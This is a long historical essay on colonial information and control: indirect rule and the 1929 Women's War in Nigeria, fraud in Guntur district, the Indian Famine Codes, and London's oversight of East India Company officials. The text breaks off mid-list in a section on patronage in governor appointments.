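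Judging by staff numbers, the emirs saved the British a good deal of work. Richens compares the Muslim north with the south, where such rulers were much rarer. In the north the number of people per officer hardly changed, from 65,000 in 1912 to 64,000 in 1938. In the south it fell from 60,000 to 45,000, and in 1937 the south had 1,439 police to the north's 885, although its population was smaller. The south also had more money, from cocoa, which could explain some of the difference. But Britain had joined the two territories in 1914 largely so that southern revenue could support the nearly bankrupt north, and even with that money the northern administration grew no faster than the population.

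### What the interpreter passed on

An order given through a ruler still had to reach him in a language he understood. Northern officers were expected to learn Hausa, which was widely spoken there, but officers who moved between provinces seldom mastered the language of each. Elsewhere the district officer often heard cases, gave orders and took petitions through an interpreter. Usually nobody else in the room understood both languages, so the interpreter could shorten a complaint or soften a threat. He could also charge a man for getting him a hearing. He normally stayed when the officer was transferred, so he knew the district's quarrels better than the new officer did.

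Clerks similarly controlled the paperwork. They wrote letters, kept court records and decided which petitions officials saw first. University of Arizona's *Intermediaries, Interpreters, and Clerks*, which summarizes a collection of essays on these employees, explains that they had little official authority but could manipulate what officials, chiefs and the population knew of one another. The posts were sought after. Nelson Mandela, who once hoped to be an interpreter or clerk, called a civil service career "a glittering prize for an African".

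Not all of this manipulation was for gain. *Intermediaries, Interpreters, And Clerks*, a review of the same book by Cashmore, a former officer in Kenya, quotes a clerk from French West Africa who described working "under the very noses of the administration" to change the course of some matters and to stop ill-intentioned officials. To an officer, a clerk who protected villagers from a bad order would have looked much the same as one who sold them exemptions.

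### Chiefs by warrant

Lugard's system needed a ruler such as an emir. Margery Perham, an influential British writer on colonial administration, argued that British rule should be a scaffolding inside which African institutions could grow. Kirk-Greene replied that the scaffolding too often surrounded empty space, according to *Masters of all they surveyed?* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of his later book. That was true of south-eastern Nigeria, where nobody had authority over a group of villages. Most Igbo and Ibibio villages settled their affairs in meetings of elders and household heads, and women had their own meetings and their own ways of punishing men who wronged them.

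British officers created such people by giving selected men a certificate, or warrant, under which they judged cases in the local native court and passed on the government's orders. The encyclopedia entry *Warrant Chiefs, Africa* describes the men chosen as willing participants or collaborators. Some had real standing at home, but others had merely been the first to come forward.

The warrant chiefs' powers grew. They called out labour to build roads and carry officials' loads. After Lugard's reforms of 1914, district officers stopped presiding over the native courts. The chiefs then sat with a clerk, who issued the summonses and was often the only person present who could read the record. A village could ignore an elder who overreached, but not a chief who could have people arrested. According to the National Archives' *Ogu Umunwanyi, Ekong Iban, Women’s War* (2023), the chiefs imposed unfair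 regulations and imprisoned their critics. Njoku (2005), in *Colonial Political Re-Engineering and the Genesis of Modern Corruption*, blames the structure of the office more than the chiefs' character, since the office had few checks on it. The argument is persuasive, because the government had removed the village's own checks and then withdrawn the officers who might have replaced them.

### The count and the Women's War

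In April 1927 the government began preparing to introduce a regular direct tax, which the people of the south-east had never paid. Officials explained its purpose and listed the male heads of households, and the tax on men took effect in April 1928, despite protests in the neighbouring province of Warri. History Today's *The Women's War Breaks Out* describes earlier warnings in 1925, when some 3,000 women protested against market tolls in April and a movement of dancing women later demanded a return to older customs. In 1929 alone, prices of palm oil and palm kernels, the region's main products, fell by up to 12 percent, while new customs duties raised the cost of imported goods.

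In September 1929 Captain J. Cook, an assistant district officer, took charge of the Bende division until another officer came back from leave. He found the tax rolls confused and decided to improve them by counting women, children and livestock as well as men. He gave the job to the warrant chiefs. One of them, Okugo of Oloko, reluctantly had a man named Mark Emeruwa do the count.

On 23 November Emeruwa found a married woman, Nwanyeruwa, pressing palm oil, and told her to count her goats, sheep and people. "Was your mother counted?" she replied. In her version he seized her by the throat. *Riot or Rebellion?* (Trask, 2004) reprints an account from Perham's 1937 book in which each seized the other. The women of Oloko had already agreed to act once they heard definitely that the government meant to tax them, and they took the quarrel as proof.

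Hansard (1929) records that a minister called the fear of a tax on women a "wholly unfounded rumour". Nobody had planned such a tax, but the women's inference was sensible. The year before, officials had counted the men and then taxed them, and now they were counting the women. Denials from chiefs and district officers therefore carried little weight. The women sent fifty of their number by train to Port Harcourt to ask the Resident, but his assurances did not settle the matter either.

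They spread the news through the markets, where thousands of women met every few days, and by sending a palm leaf from village to village as a call for help. Crowds went to Okugo's house to "sit on" him, a customary punishment in which women sang and danced around a man's home for days. They damaged the house and then marched to the district office at Bende to demand the chief's cap of office. The district officer estimated the crowd at more than ten thousand. He arrested Okugo and threw them the cap. On 4 December a court sentenced Okugo to two years in prison. The National Archives gives the charge as spreading news likely to create alarm, and Perham gives it as assault. The government had imprisoned a chief over the consequences of its own officer's order.

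This did not end the protests. In Calabar province officers were carrying out a similar count on the Resident's instructions. One cadet found villages empty because the people had fled with their animals, so he counted the houses and the goats' tethering pegs. A crowd assaulted another cadet and took his tax register. Women burned native courts, opened lock-ups, cut telegraph wires and looted European stores and clerks' houses. Perham puts the disturbed area at 6,000 square miles, with about two million people, and writes that crowds attacked native courts in sixteen centres.

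Nearly all the dead were women. On 11 December a British doctor driving through a crowd knocked down two women, who later died. On 15 December, at Utu Etim Ekpo, soldiers fired rifles and a Lewis gun, a light machine gun, killing 18 women and wounding 19. The worst shooting came at Opobo on 16 December, or 17 December by Perham's dating. The district officer had agreed to meet seven leaders, but about 1,500 women came. They asked for copies of his notes of the discussion, then demanded that he put the copies in envelopes and stamp them. As the crowd pushed against the fence and struck at him with sticks, the lieutenant in command shot one of the leaders and his men fired two volleys. Thirty-one women and one man died. The three incidents killed 52 people in all. The first official figure, in Hansard (1930), was 48, with only four dead at Utu Etim Ekpo.

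### The inquiry and the reforms

By 20 December troops had control of the area. The government then punished whole communities by burning huts, destroying property and imposing fines. The governor had already appointed a commission of inquiry, and in January 1930 he replaced it with a broader one under the Chief Justice. Its members included two Africans and two Europeans from outside the government, and one European official.

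The commission heard hundreds of witnesses but depended on interpreters for much of what it learned. The historian Ngozi Edeagu, whom the National Archives cites, describes people whose first language was not English translating testimony into English and back. One witness, Emmanuel Nwumba Inyama, could not tell the commission what the women were singing because he did not know their dialect. The commission never worked out how the women had mobilised so quickly. Its report listed several disturbances led by women in the same provinces in the 1920s, yet the Colonial Secretary thought such disturbances were unknown in the Empire.

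The commission investigated 13 shootings and found eight unjustified, including the one at Utu Etim Ekpo, according to a question from the MP Frank Horrabin in Hansard (1930). Three months later, the government announced that it accepted various reforms but saw no ground for disciplining the officers in command of the troops, Hansard (1931) reports.

The commission recommended pardons for Okugo and Emeruwa, a new inquiry into the native courts, and an end to estimating the number of taxable men from the number of houses. It also wanted town meetings to choose court members, who would serve fixed terms instead of for life. British Online Archives' *The Women’s War in Colonial Nigeria, 1929* states that the government abolished the warrant chief system in 1930 and appointed women to native courts. Replacing the chiefs took longer, as officers spent the early 1930s going from clan to clan and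 reporting on how each had governed itself. The government then based new councils and courts on their reports. A visiting official from Sierra Leone noted in 1935 that officers had to trace a people's history before reorganising its government, but were not to reject a sound system merely because it departed from the past.

### Was there a custom to find?

That instruction assumed that an officer who asked carefully enough would learn what the custom was. In *No Condition Is Permanent* (1993), the economic historian Sara Berry argued that he could not, because asking started arguments. When officials made it known that custom would decide who became chief or who held land, everyone with a claim had a reason to produce a history to support it. An official in the Gold Coast complained that little was known of ancient tradition, but that the manufacture of new ones had become "a rural industry".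 The courts repeatedly reopened the same questions because officials kept adjusting the boundaries of native administrations and often deliberately left customary law unwritten to keep it flexible.

Richens explains why Berry thought this mattered economically. Chiefs pursued land cases until they could borrow no more, and their farmers bore the cost. Families also spent money on the weddings, funerals and other ceremonies that gave them standing in a dispute, and had less to invest in the land. A survey of 187 Nigerian cocoa-farming families in 1951–52 found that they spent an average of 4 percent of their income on social and ceremonial expenses. Markus Goldstein and Christopher Udry tested the idea in present-day Ghana. People with few connections to village power were much more likely to lose a field while it lay fallow, so they rested their land too briefly and harvested less.

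Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan political scientist, described indirect rule as a much harsher system, which he called "decentralised despotism" in *Citizen and Subject* (1996). A chief collected the tax, judged the cases and commanded the police, and the colonial government backed him, so his subjects had nobody independent to appeal to. Mamdani also argued that Africans were governed by the law of their particular tribe, not by one law for all. Revolts against chiefs therefore took a tribal form, and so did much of politics after independence.

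Berry and Mamdani agree that officials ruled through something they called custom and that villagers suffered for it. They disagree about how settled custom was. Mamdani describes chiefs enforcing it, while Berry describes them constantly defending their version of it against rivals. Events in the south-east give some support to each. Warrant chiefs did jail their critics, and officers rarely stopped them, but within two weeks of Nwanyeruwa's quarrel a crowd had a chief's cap and the chief was in prison. If Mamdani is right, officers could have curbed the chiefs by inspecting them closely and giving their subjects an independent court. On Berry's account, officers would have found no settled answer about what custom was, even with honest chiefs and tireless inspectors.

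It is harder to establish how much the chiefs took. Frankema contrasts Mamdani's picture of officials and chiefs eager for revenue with that of the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst, who saw colonial states as cheap and not very good at collecting taxes. The Nigerian figure of five days' wages supports Herbst on the government's own income, but the accounts Frankema used did not include what chiefs kept for themselves.

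### Did a thinner line leave poorer countries?

Richens tested whether the number of colonial administrators had a lasting effect on economic growth. Across 33 British, French and Belgian colonies, he compared the number of European administrators per 100,000 Africans in the late 1930s with average yearly growth in income per head from 1960, or from independence, to 1992. Without controls, one more administrator per 100,000 people was associated with growth about 0.17 percentage points faster per year. With controls for factors such as initial income, ethnic diversity and the size of the European population, the figure stayed between 0.13 and 0.20.

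He then asked whether the effect depended on the kind of society the British, French or Belgians had found. For this he used an index of the share of a country's people whose ethnic group had a centralised political system before colonial rule. His equation, in words, is:

growth = constant + 0.134 × line − 0.177 × (line × centralisation) + controls + error

The centralisation index has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. In a country of average centralisation, an extra administrator per 100,000 people went with 0.13 points more annual growth. In a country one standard deviation less centralised, it went with 0.31 points more, and in a country one standard deviation more centralised, the difference was about zero. If these estimates are taken literally, Sierra Leone would have grown a full point faster each year with as many administrators per head as neighbouring Guinea.

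This fits the contrast between the emirates and the Igbo villages. It also helps explain why, as Iyer found, India's princely states ended up with more schools and roads than districts under British collectors. Richens's result suggests that indirect rule did little harm where local rulers already had a working state, as many princes did. But the two studies measure different things, so neither can confirm the other.

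Richens leans towards Berry's explanation because a thicker line of officers was associated with more private investment after independence but had no clear link to public investment. If weak governments were the main legacy, public investment should have suffered most. He warns against reading much into this, since it rests on about 25 countries.

The main result has weaknesses. Colonies with more revenue and more wage labour had more administrators, and anything else about those places that helped growth could produce the same pattern. Richens controls for several such factors, but some of his regressions have ten variables and only 30 countries. He also had to estimate the French figures for separate territories. For West Africa he applied the 1921 distribution of staff to the 1936 total, which gives Niger six administrators. When he replaced his index of centralisation with two others,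 the link between the line and growth remained in decentralised societies but was no longer significant at the average level of centralisation.

In a simpler comparison, Richens sorts 17 countries into four groups. Among the decentralised countries, the three with a thick line grew 1.5 percent a year, while the four with a thin line did not grow. Among the centralised ones, the seven with a thick line grew 1.4 percent a year and the three with a thin line grew 0.5 percent. But those seven include Botswana, which grew by more than 5 percent a year. The other six average less than 0.8 percent, so most of the gap between the centralised groups comes from Botswana.

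## What could the officers not find out?

In 1929 the British officers in south-eastern Nigeria did not know that a head count could start a revolt. They had governed the region for about thirty years and learned much of what they knew through interpreters. The British in India had been there far longer and employed many more people to keep records, but they too missed things that everyone in a district knew. Bayly (1996) argued in *Empire and Information* that the East India Company heard a good deal of what Indians were saying between about 1780 and 1830, but less after that, although its files kept growing.

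### The networks the Company inherited

Long before the Company arrived, rulers in northern India employed runners, or *harkaras*, who carried messages and spied on the way. Newswriters sent the rulers regular letters from other courts, and secretaries, or *munshis*, handled their correspondence in Persian, the language of government. Roque (2016), reviewing Bayly's book, describes these networks as decentralized and volatile, since they could turn against the rulers who used them. The Company took over the networks by hiring the secretaries, reading the newswriters' letters and running its post along the old routes. Bayly thinks this explains how it was able to conquer the northern plains.

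His evidence includes places where the method failed. The Company fought Nepal in 1814–16 and Burma in 1824–26 without getting inside either country's networks, and it conquered neither. Other explanations for its failure to conquer them are at least as good. Nepal's soldiers held steep mountains, and in Burma disease killed far more of the Company's men than the enemy did. The Company won both wars and took territory after each, so poor intelligence can't have been decisive.

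Even on the plains, the Company inherited only part of what an Indian ruler knew. Bayly describes two kinds of knowledge that did not come from spies. Patrimonial knowledge was a ruler's detailed acquaintance with his own nobles and magnates, and affective knowledge came from sharing a religion with people or marrying into their families. British officers could pay a runner for his reports, but few had Indian relatives to tell them what people had been saying at a wedding. According to Bayly, they also never understood the politics conveyed by the elaborate style of Persian letters.

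Around 1830 the Company began to rely less on Indian informants and more on surveys. Officials who believed in European "useful knowledge" had less respect for what informants could tell them, and in 1837 the government gave up Persian as its official language, which made the old secretaries less valuable. Surveyors mapped fields, settlement officers classed soils, and in 1871–72 officials carried out the first census of most of India. This work recorded names and numbers, such as how much land a man held or how many people lived in his village, but not what he thought of the government.

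Bayly defines information as everyday claims about what is going on, and knowledge as information sorted into categories. In those terms, the Company after 1830 was gaining knowledge and losing information. To make up some of the loss, provincial governments from the 1860s had translators summarise the Indian-language newspapers, but so few people could read that the summaries covered the opinions of a small minority.

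### What is an information panic?

Bayly used "information panic" to mean official alarm caused by signs that officers could not interpret. He thought such panics began below the district office, in a "zone of ignorance" where the government's institutions met local society without becoming part of it. His examples include scares about well-poisoners, religious fanatics and criminal guilds. The best known is the scare about the Thugs.

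William Sleeman, a British officer, ran the Narsinghpur district in central India from 1822 to 1824. Around 1830, captured robbers told him that a gang of professional murderers had lived within four hundred yards of his court during that time. The robbers belonged to gangs that joined travellers on the road, won their trust, strangled them and buried the bodies. Sleeman later wrote that when he ran the district, he had believed no ordinary theft could happen there without his hearing of it, and would have thought anyone who told him about the murderers was mad.

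Sleeman spared prisoners who informed on others, and used what they told him to draw up family trees of the gangs. He concluded that the Thugs were a hereditary fraternity, spread across India and devoted to the goddess Kali. An 1836 act made having ever belonged to a gang of Thugs punishable by life imprisonment, so prosecutors no longer had to prove a particular murder. In the following years, the courts hanged several hundred men.

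Informers led officers to the graves, so the murders were real, but it is doubtful that the Thugs were a secret, India-wide religious order. The historian Kim Wagner's *Thuggee* (2007) treats them as bandits, many of them protected by local landholders. Sleeman had strong reasons to find a conspiracy, and his informers stayed alive only as long as they had more names to give.

Bayly used cases like this one to argue that the worst falsehoods in European writing about the East came from officials' weakness and fear in places they did not control. A common view when he wrote, set out by the literary critic Edward Said in *Orientalism* (1978), was that such writing was a means of dominating the East. Bayly agreed with Said that much of it was false. He compared the panics to European fears of witches and Jesuits. If he is right, stereotypes should be wildest where officers had the fewest informants,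 and he found that pattern in Nepal and Burma too.

Roque, who admires the book, calls the idea of an information panic "loosely defined". It is hard to say in advance which alarms should count as panics, and ignorance is not their only possible cause. Sleeman's campaign gave him a department of his own and made his name, so ambition could also have led him to exaggerate the threat. Still, his case shows that he misjudged the district both when it seemed quiet in 1822–24 and during the alarm of the 1830s, and both times he depended on what a few people chose to tell him.

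### The silent combination in Guntur

Sleeman at least found out that something was wrong. In Guntur, a Telugu-speaking district on the coast of Madras, the collector's own staff kept him uninformed. The American historian Robert Eric Frykenberg studied the district in a thesis, *The Administration of Guntur District* (1961), and a book, *Guntur District 1788–1848* (1965), which begins in the year the Company acquired the district.

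Guntur at first paid its revenue through landlords. Many were already in debt when a famine in 1832–33 killed perhaps a third of the district's people. The government then had to take estates under its own management, so the collector's Indian subordinates began dealing directly with the villages. Few British officers were there to watch them. Frykenberg (1962), in *British Society in Guntur During the Early Nineteenth Century*, notes that even districts without landlords, such as Tanjore and Cuddapah, rarely had more than fifteen officers.

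The sheristadar, who ran the collector's central office, was the most important of the Indian subordinates. He prepared the accounts and letters that the collector signed, and advised the collector on appointments and petitions. In Guntur the sheristadar led a group of Maratha Brahmans from families that had long supplied clerks and revenue officers to governments across southern India.

Frykenberg found that between 1837 and 1845 a "silent combination of local forces" profited at the state's expense. A village in Madras could pay less tax than it owed if its accountant left fields off the register, entered taxable land as tax-free, or reported a bad harvest so that the government would forgive part of the tax. Each method required the officials above the accountant to keep quiet, and the village could pay them to do so out of what it saved. Frykenberg describes village money reaching ever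 higher levels of the administration.

The district officials gained rank as well as money. In Frykenberg's account, they replaced the landlords and acted in the government's name without supervision. When one of them married off a daughter or built a shrine, the villages sent special contributions. But the villages often came out ahead in their bargains with the officials, which is why he compares the district to Gulliver, tied down by Lilliputians with countless small threads. Farmers, accountants and officials all knew of the arrangement and could profit from it, while the government bore the loss without knowing.

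### Why did the collectors miss it?

Some of the signs, such as a shrine or a large wedding, were in plain view. But an official whose neighbours contributed to his shrine might simply be popular. The government's losses were also easy to explain, because a district that had just lost so many people and landlords would have paid less even under honest management.

Collectors also depended on the sheristadar to tell them what the accounts meant, and the central offices in Madras kept many of their accounts in Marathi, which few British officers there could read. Frykenberg also cites a lack of accurate information from the villages and a lack of support from Madras as causes. A collector who suspected his sheristadar would have had to run the district without the one man who understood its paperwork, and could not rely on his superiors to back him.

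Madras did supervise its collectors, but on the wrong matters. John Norton, a critic of the Madras government whom Frykenberg quotes, joked in 1854 that "the upcountry Collector dare hardly shave without a circular order". He also complained that officers rose by seniority regardless of merit. A difficult district therefore got whoever was next in line for promotion as its collector, whether or not he was good at detecting fraud.

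The sheristadar also outlasted the collectors. When the head sheristadar, Shashagiri Rao, petitioned the government in December 1845, he enclosed letters going back to 1827, including one to him from a Briton named Whish. A new collector who doubted him would have had only a few months of his own impressions to weigh against eighteen years of correspondence.

The government found out only when it sent somebody from outside the district. It chose Walter Elliot, a Madras civil servant who had spent about ten years in the Maratha country of western India and so probably needed less help with the accounts than most of his colleagues. His report of April 1846 ran to more than a hundred paragraphs and included a chart of the officers who had served in Guntur, which suggests that he considered their turnover part of the explanation. Elliot could compare the district's affairs over many years, whereas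 each collector mostly saw only his own term. He also did not have to work with the sheristadar afterwards. The report does not appear in the Madras revenue proceedings until December 1847, twenty months later.

Frykenberg relied heavily on the records of the government that had lost the money, and its officers naturally saw corruption. Villagers may have regarded a contribution to an official's wedding as an ordinary gift to a powerful man, like those their landlords had expected. The line between a customary present and a bribe was probably as open to argument in Guntur as custom was in the Gold Coast. That affects how harshly to judge Shashagiri Rao and his colleagues, but not the finding about control, because either way the collectors did not know how their own district worked.

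### Why did the accounts always agree?

Section officers, inspectors and clerks spent much of their time comparing one set of accounts with another, but this did little good because a false figure could be copied from one set to the next. Suppose a village has 1,000 acres under crops, taxed at two rupees an acre, and so owes 2,000 rupees. The accountant enters 850 acres. The tahsil office copies his figure and demands 1,700 rupees, which the village pays in full and on time. The district treasury receives 1,700 rupees, and the accountant-general's books match the cash. The checks find no discrepancy, although the village has underpaid by 300 rupees, which it can share with those who helped it.

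An honest village of the same size might have a poor harvest. Its accountant enters all 1,000 acres, but the village can pay only 1,900 rupees. It appears on the collector's list with arrears of 100 rupees, and the tahsildar sends someone to find out why. The checks therefore directed the collector's attention to the honest village rather than the dishonest one.

Two records that agree are good evidence only if different people made them independently. In the revenue system, nearly every figure above the village was a copy or a sum of what the village accountant had written, so agreement between the village, tahsil and district records showed mainly that the clerks had copied and added correctly. The inspector and the tahsildar were supposed to check the entries in the field, but a village that saved money through a false entry would share it with them.

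Officials in Madras were still checking one set of accounts against another a generation after Guntur. The Madras government series *Reports on The Settlement of The Land Revenue* includes a report from about 1868–69 on Ganjam, further up the same coast. It describes how a clerk from the collector's own office went through the village and tahsil accounts and pointed out discrepancies and omissions "to the parties concerned". The report calls most of the accountants in two tahsils incompetent and says that replacing them was impracticable. The clerk's check would have caught careless accountants, but not a careful one whose false entries were consistent. Pointing out suspect entries also taught the accountants what the office noticed. In Guntur, such a clerk would have come from the sheristadar's own staff.

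The same difficulty affects officers' praise of their subordinates. In August 1872 the acting sub-collector at Rajahmundry, A. J. Stuart, recorded his "entire satisfaction" with his sheristadar, as he had in previous years. His report is in a later volume of *Reports on The Settlement of The Land Revenue*. He may have been right, but a collector would have seen a smooth year with no complaints under either an excellent sheristadar or one like Guntur's, so we can't tell from Stuart's satisfaction which kind he had.

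A survey was a much better check because surveyors measured the fields themselves and reported to their own department. When Madras began surveying its districts systematically in the late 1850s, the surveyors commonly found more land under cultivation than the village accounts had shown. They could be bribed too, but they came from elsewhere and soon left, so a village could not build up the understanding with them that it had with its tahsildar. However, a survey was expensive and took years, and afterwards the village accountant went back to keeping the register.

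### The watchman who put down what he pleased

People who distrust official figures still tell a story about Indian statistics, usually attributing it to Sir Josiah Stamp, a British economist and former tax official. Stamp printed it in *Some Economic Factors in Modern Life* (1929) to illustrate how the original source of a figure can be its weakest link. He credited it to Harold Cox, a journalist and former member of Parliament who taught mathematics at a college in Aligarh in the mid-1880s.

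As a young man, Cox quoted some Indian statistics to an English judge, who told him he would quote them less confidently when he was older. The judge said the government loved to collect figures, add them up and turn them into wonderful diagrams, but every one of them came in the first place from the village watchman, "who just puts down what he damn pleases".

The story is therefore a remark by an unnamed judge, which Stamp published at second hand some forty years later. It is weak evidence about Indian statistics, and its claim that every figure came from the watchman is wrong. Village accountants supplied the crop figures in provinces that had them, and trade figures came from ports and railways. Watchmen mainly reported births, deaths and crimes to the police station. In Bengal, where the Permanent Settlement had left the government without village accountants, officials also used watchmen's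 reports to estimate how much land was under crops.

The judge had a point about births and deaths. Most watchmen could not write, so a constable or clerk took down what they remembered, and they put a very large share of deaths down to "fever". The ten-yearly census later gave the government an independent check. By comparing the number of people of each age in one census with the next, actuaries could work out roughly how many must have been born and died in between, and their estimates were well above the numbers registered. The watchman was probably not lying, as he had little to gain from it, but nobody had given him a reason to be accurate either. Such errors are easier to correct than those in Guntur, because nobody is working to keep them in place.

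### What the Famine Codes did differently

Bad information led to the most deaths when it concerned famine, and the government eventually designed a warning system that relied much less on subordinates' honesty. In 1880, after a famine in 1876–78 had killed more than five million people, a commission under Sir Richard Strachey recommended standing rules for relief. The central government circulated a model code in 1883, and the provinces drew up their own versions, which became known as the Famine Codes.

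The codes required district officers to watch for signs of distress, including a sharp rise in grain prices, traders refusing credit, people wandering in search of work or food, and an increase in petty theft. When these signs appeared, the officer opened test works, where anyone could earn a bare subsistence wage by hard manual labour, such as breaking stones or digging reservoirs. If few people came, he could close them. If large numbers came and kept coming, the government had to recognise distress and open larger relief works, with free food for those who could not work.

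Grain prices were hard to falsify because so many people knew them. Nobody outside a village could contradict an accountant who invented a harvest, but any shopper or merchant in the town could contradict a tahsildar who reported a false price, and the price would not match those in the next district. Turnout at relief works was reliable because a family with food at home would not walk for miles to break stones for a day's worth of grain. The officer could therefore see that those who came were in need without relying on anyone's description of their hunger.

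The two signs also made up for each other's weaknesses. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that labourers who have lost their wages can starve while grain is cheap. Prices give no warning then, but those labourers would still turn up at a test work. Turnout could mislead too, because overseers could pad the lists of workers and pocket the extra wages, and hard labour at low pay kept away the sick, the old and some who were too proud to come. But an officer could check a list in a morning by counting the people in front of him.

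The codes worked only if the government was willing to act on the signs. Millions died in the famines of 1896–97 and 1899–1900, when the codes were in force. In Bengal the price of rice more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943, a clear warning of the kind the code relied on. But the provincial government never declared a famine, and between two and three million people died. The acting governor explained to the viceroy that the province did not have the food to provide the rations the code required.

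### Missing, falsified and misread facts

Officers could fail to know something because nobody had collected the information, because somebody had falsified it, or because they had the facts and misunderstood them. An officer at his desk had trouble telling these problems apart, but each needed a different remedy.

| Gap | Example | What the officer had in front of him | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
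| Nobody collected the fact | Indian opinion after 1830 | Full records of land and people | New sources, such as informants |
| Somebody falsified the fact | Guntur, 1837–45 | Accounts that agreed with each other | A check by outsiders, or a sign that is expensive to fake |
| Officers misread the fact | Orissa, 1865–66 | Correct reports of rising prices | A rule fixed in advance, or somebody able to explain the sign |

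Using the remedy for one gap on another could make matters worse. Asking for more returns makes sense when nobody has collected a fact, but if the village accountant is falsifying his returns, it gives him more columns to fill in and the collector more figures that agree with each other. Better interpreters and more sympathetic officers could have prevented some information panics, but they would have done little in Guntur, where the accounts were easy to understand but wrong.

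Extra staff and extra checks did least to prevent misreading, because the officers already had the information they needed. They misread some of the warning signs of 1857, and also the evidence before the famine in Orissa. The rains failed there in 1865, and by the autumn officials knew that the price of rice had risen steeply. Many of them thought this meant that merchants were holding back stocks, which they would sell in time. When the senior official in Orissa asked early in 1866 for permission to import rice, the Board of Revenue in Calcutta refused, replying that traders would bring rice in themselves if the market justified it and that government interference could only do harm. The stocks were far smaller than officials believed. The government changed its mind at the end of May, when the monsoon was about to cut off the coast and the roads. Very little rice got through for months,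 and about a million people died.

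## How did London control its own officials?

Collectors depended on their subordinates for information, and the authorities in London depended in the same way on the officials they were supposed to supervise. The Company's 24 directors, elected by its shareholders, governed by letter. In the mid-eighteenth century a ship took about six months to sail from Calcutta to London, so the directors usually waited more than a year for the answer to a question. The answer came from the governor of Bengal and his council, whose conduct the directors wanted to judge.

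While the Company only traded, the directors could check their employees' work fairly well because the goods came back to London. They could open a bale of cloth, compare it with the invoice and see what it sold for. Once the employees began making treaties and fighting wars, the directors received nothing they could inspect so easily.

### How the directors lost control of Bengal

The Company paid its employees very little: a writer, the most junior clerk, earned £5 a year. Employees made up the difference by trading for themselves within Asia, which the Company allowed as long as they left the trade with Europe alone. The nawab, Bengal's ruler, limited this private trade until June 1757, when Robert Clive, the commander of the Company's troops, defeated him at Plassey. Clive had secretly agreed to put one of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar, on the throne. Mir Jafar paid well in return.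 Clive alone received about £234,000, and later an income from land revenue of some £27,000 a year.

Other employees learned that they could make more money by replacing the nawab than by trading. The council in Calcutta replaced Mir Jafar in 1760, restored him in 1763 and chose his successor in 1765, and its members collected presents each time. A House of Commons committee later traced more than £2 million in presents given between 1757 and 1765.

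Private trade also started a war. The Mughal emperor had exempted the Company's exports from Bengal's internal customs duties, and its employees used the Company's passes to move their own salt, tobacco and betel nut duty-free. Indian merchants, who had to pay, could not compete. Mir Qasim, the nawab whom the council had installed in 1760, complained and then abolished the duties for everyone, which ended the employees' advantage. Most of the council insisted that he tax Indian merchants again. Fighting broke out in the summer of 1763, and the Company's army won the deciding battle, at Buxar, in October 1764. The directors' letter forbidding the employees' trade in these goods was dated February 1764, more than six months after the war began.

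Clive returned as governor in 1765 and obtained the right to collect Bengal's revenue, which turned the Company into a government. The directors learned of it the following year. Clive expected a surplus of more than £1.6 million a year, and the shareholders voted themselves higher dividends. The army's costs then rose, and a famine in 1769–70 killed a large part of Bengal's population. Employees who wanted to send their fortunes home paid them into the Calcutta treasury in return for bills that the directors had to honour in London. In 1772 the Company could not pay its debts and asked the British government for a loan.

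### What each remedy was meant to fix

The directors dealt with presents first. In 1764 they drew up covenants that bound employees who signed them to hand over any gift worth more than 4,000 rupees. The covenants reached Calcutta in January 1765. Mir Jafar died the next month, and the councillors, who had not yet signed, took presents from the heir they chose. Clive made them sign when he arrived in May. The service was eventually named after the covenants, as the Covenanted Civil Service, which Spangenberg (1976), in *British Bureaucracy in India*, traces to the 1780s and 1790s.

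A promise did nothing about the low pay that had made presents and private trade so attractive. Clive gave senior employees a monopoly of the salt trade and divided the profits by rank, so Bengal's salt consumers in effect paid them a salary. The directors rejected this and gave them a commission on the revenue instead. Even after Parliament forbade collectors to trade, they continued under the names of friends and relatives. Cornwallis, who arrived in 1786, raised their pay to 1,500 rupees a month plus a commission, and dismissed men who broke the rules. The ban on trade now had some force because collectors had more to lose if they were dismissed.

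Parliament tried to give London a second source of information. The Regulating Act of 1773, a condition of the government's help with the Company's debts, put Bengal under a governor-general and four councillors, who decided by majority vote. It paid the governor-general £25,000 a year and each councillor £10,000, forbade them to trade, and banned presents throughout the service. The directors had to show ministers what their officials wrote. Three of the councillors arrived from Britain in 1774 and outvoted the governor-general, Warren Hastings, for two years. London received two accounts of most disputes, but ministers six months away had little way to tell which was right, and the quarrel held up business in Calcutta. In 1786 Parliament gave the governor-general power to overrule his council.

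The India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could read and alter the East India Company directors' letters to India. The act also instructed officials in India not to start wars of conquest. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, nevertheless conquered or annexed large parts of southern and northern India. His superiors lost patience with the cost and replaced him, but they kept most of the land. A later governor-general could reasonably conclude that he might lose his post for a successful war but would face little other punishment.

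Reviewing an official's conduct after he came home was no quicker. Parliament impeached Hastings for misgovernment, and his trial lasted from 1788 until his acquittal in 1795, ten years after he had left India.

London next changed how officials were chosen and trained. In 1806 the Company opened a college, which soon moved to Haileybury near London, so that boys would no longer go straight to desk jobs in Calcutta. They studied law, political economy and Indian languages for about two years. But the directors still nominated the students, and many came from families that had supplied officials for generations. Parliament ended nomination in 1853, and from 1855 candidates competed in an open examination, which was meant to end the directors' control over appointments and attract the best university graduates.

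The telegraph finally shortened the delay. From 1870 reliable lines carried messages between London and India within hours, so a minister could forbid something before it happened, though officials could still disobey. In September 1878 London told Lord Lytton, the viceroy, to hold back a mission to Afghanistan until Russia had replied to a protest. Lytton sent it anyway, the Afghans turned it back at the frontier, and Britain was at war with them by November. London also still depended on reports written by its officials abroad. The archivist Mandy Banton said of colonies under the Crown that the government at home "cannot judge except on the governor's local information".

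### When the minister knew the governor

If London could not watch its governors closely, its choice of governors mattered a great deal. The Colonial Office ran most colonies other than India, which had its own ministry. Until 1930, the Secretary of State, who was the Colonial Office's political head, could appoint governors at his own discretion, a practice called patronage. The economist Guo Xu tested the effects of this practice in *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) and concluded that it worked badly, even though a minister may know whom to trust and a governor may work harder for a friend.

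A 2017 version of the paper, *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2017), sets out the data. Xu digitised more than 3,000 volumes of staff lists and colonial accounts covering 456 governors and 70 colonies from 1854 to 1966. He could not observe friendship, so he counted a governor as connected to the minister if any of four things was true:

- They had a common ancestor and were no more than 16 steps apart in the family tree.
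- Both held hereditary titles.
- Both had gone to Eton, the school that nearly half the ministers had attended.
- Both had gone to Oxford or Cambridge.

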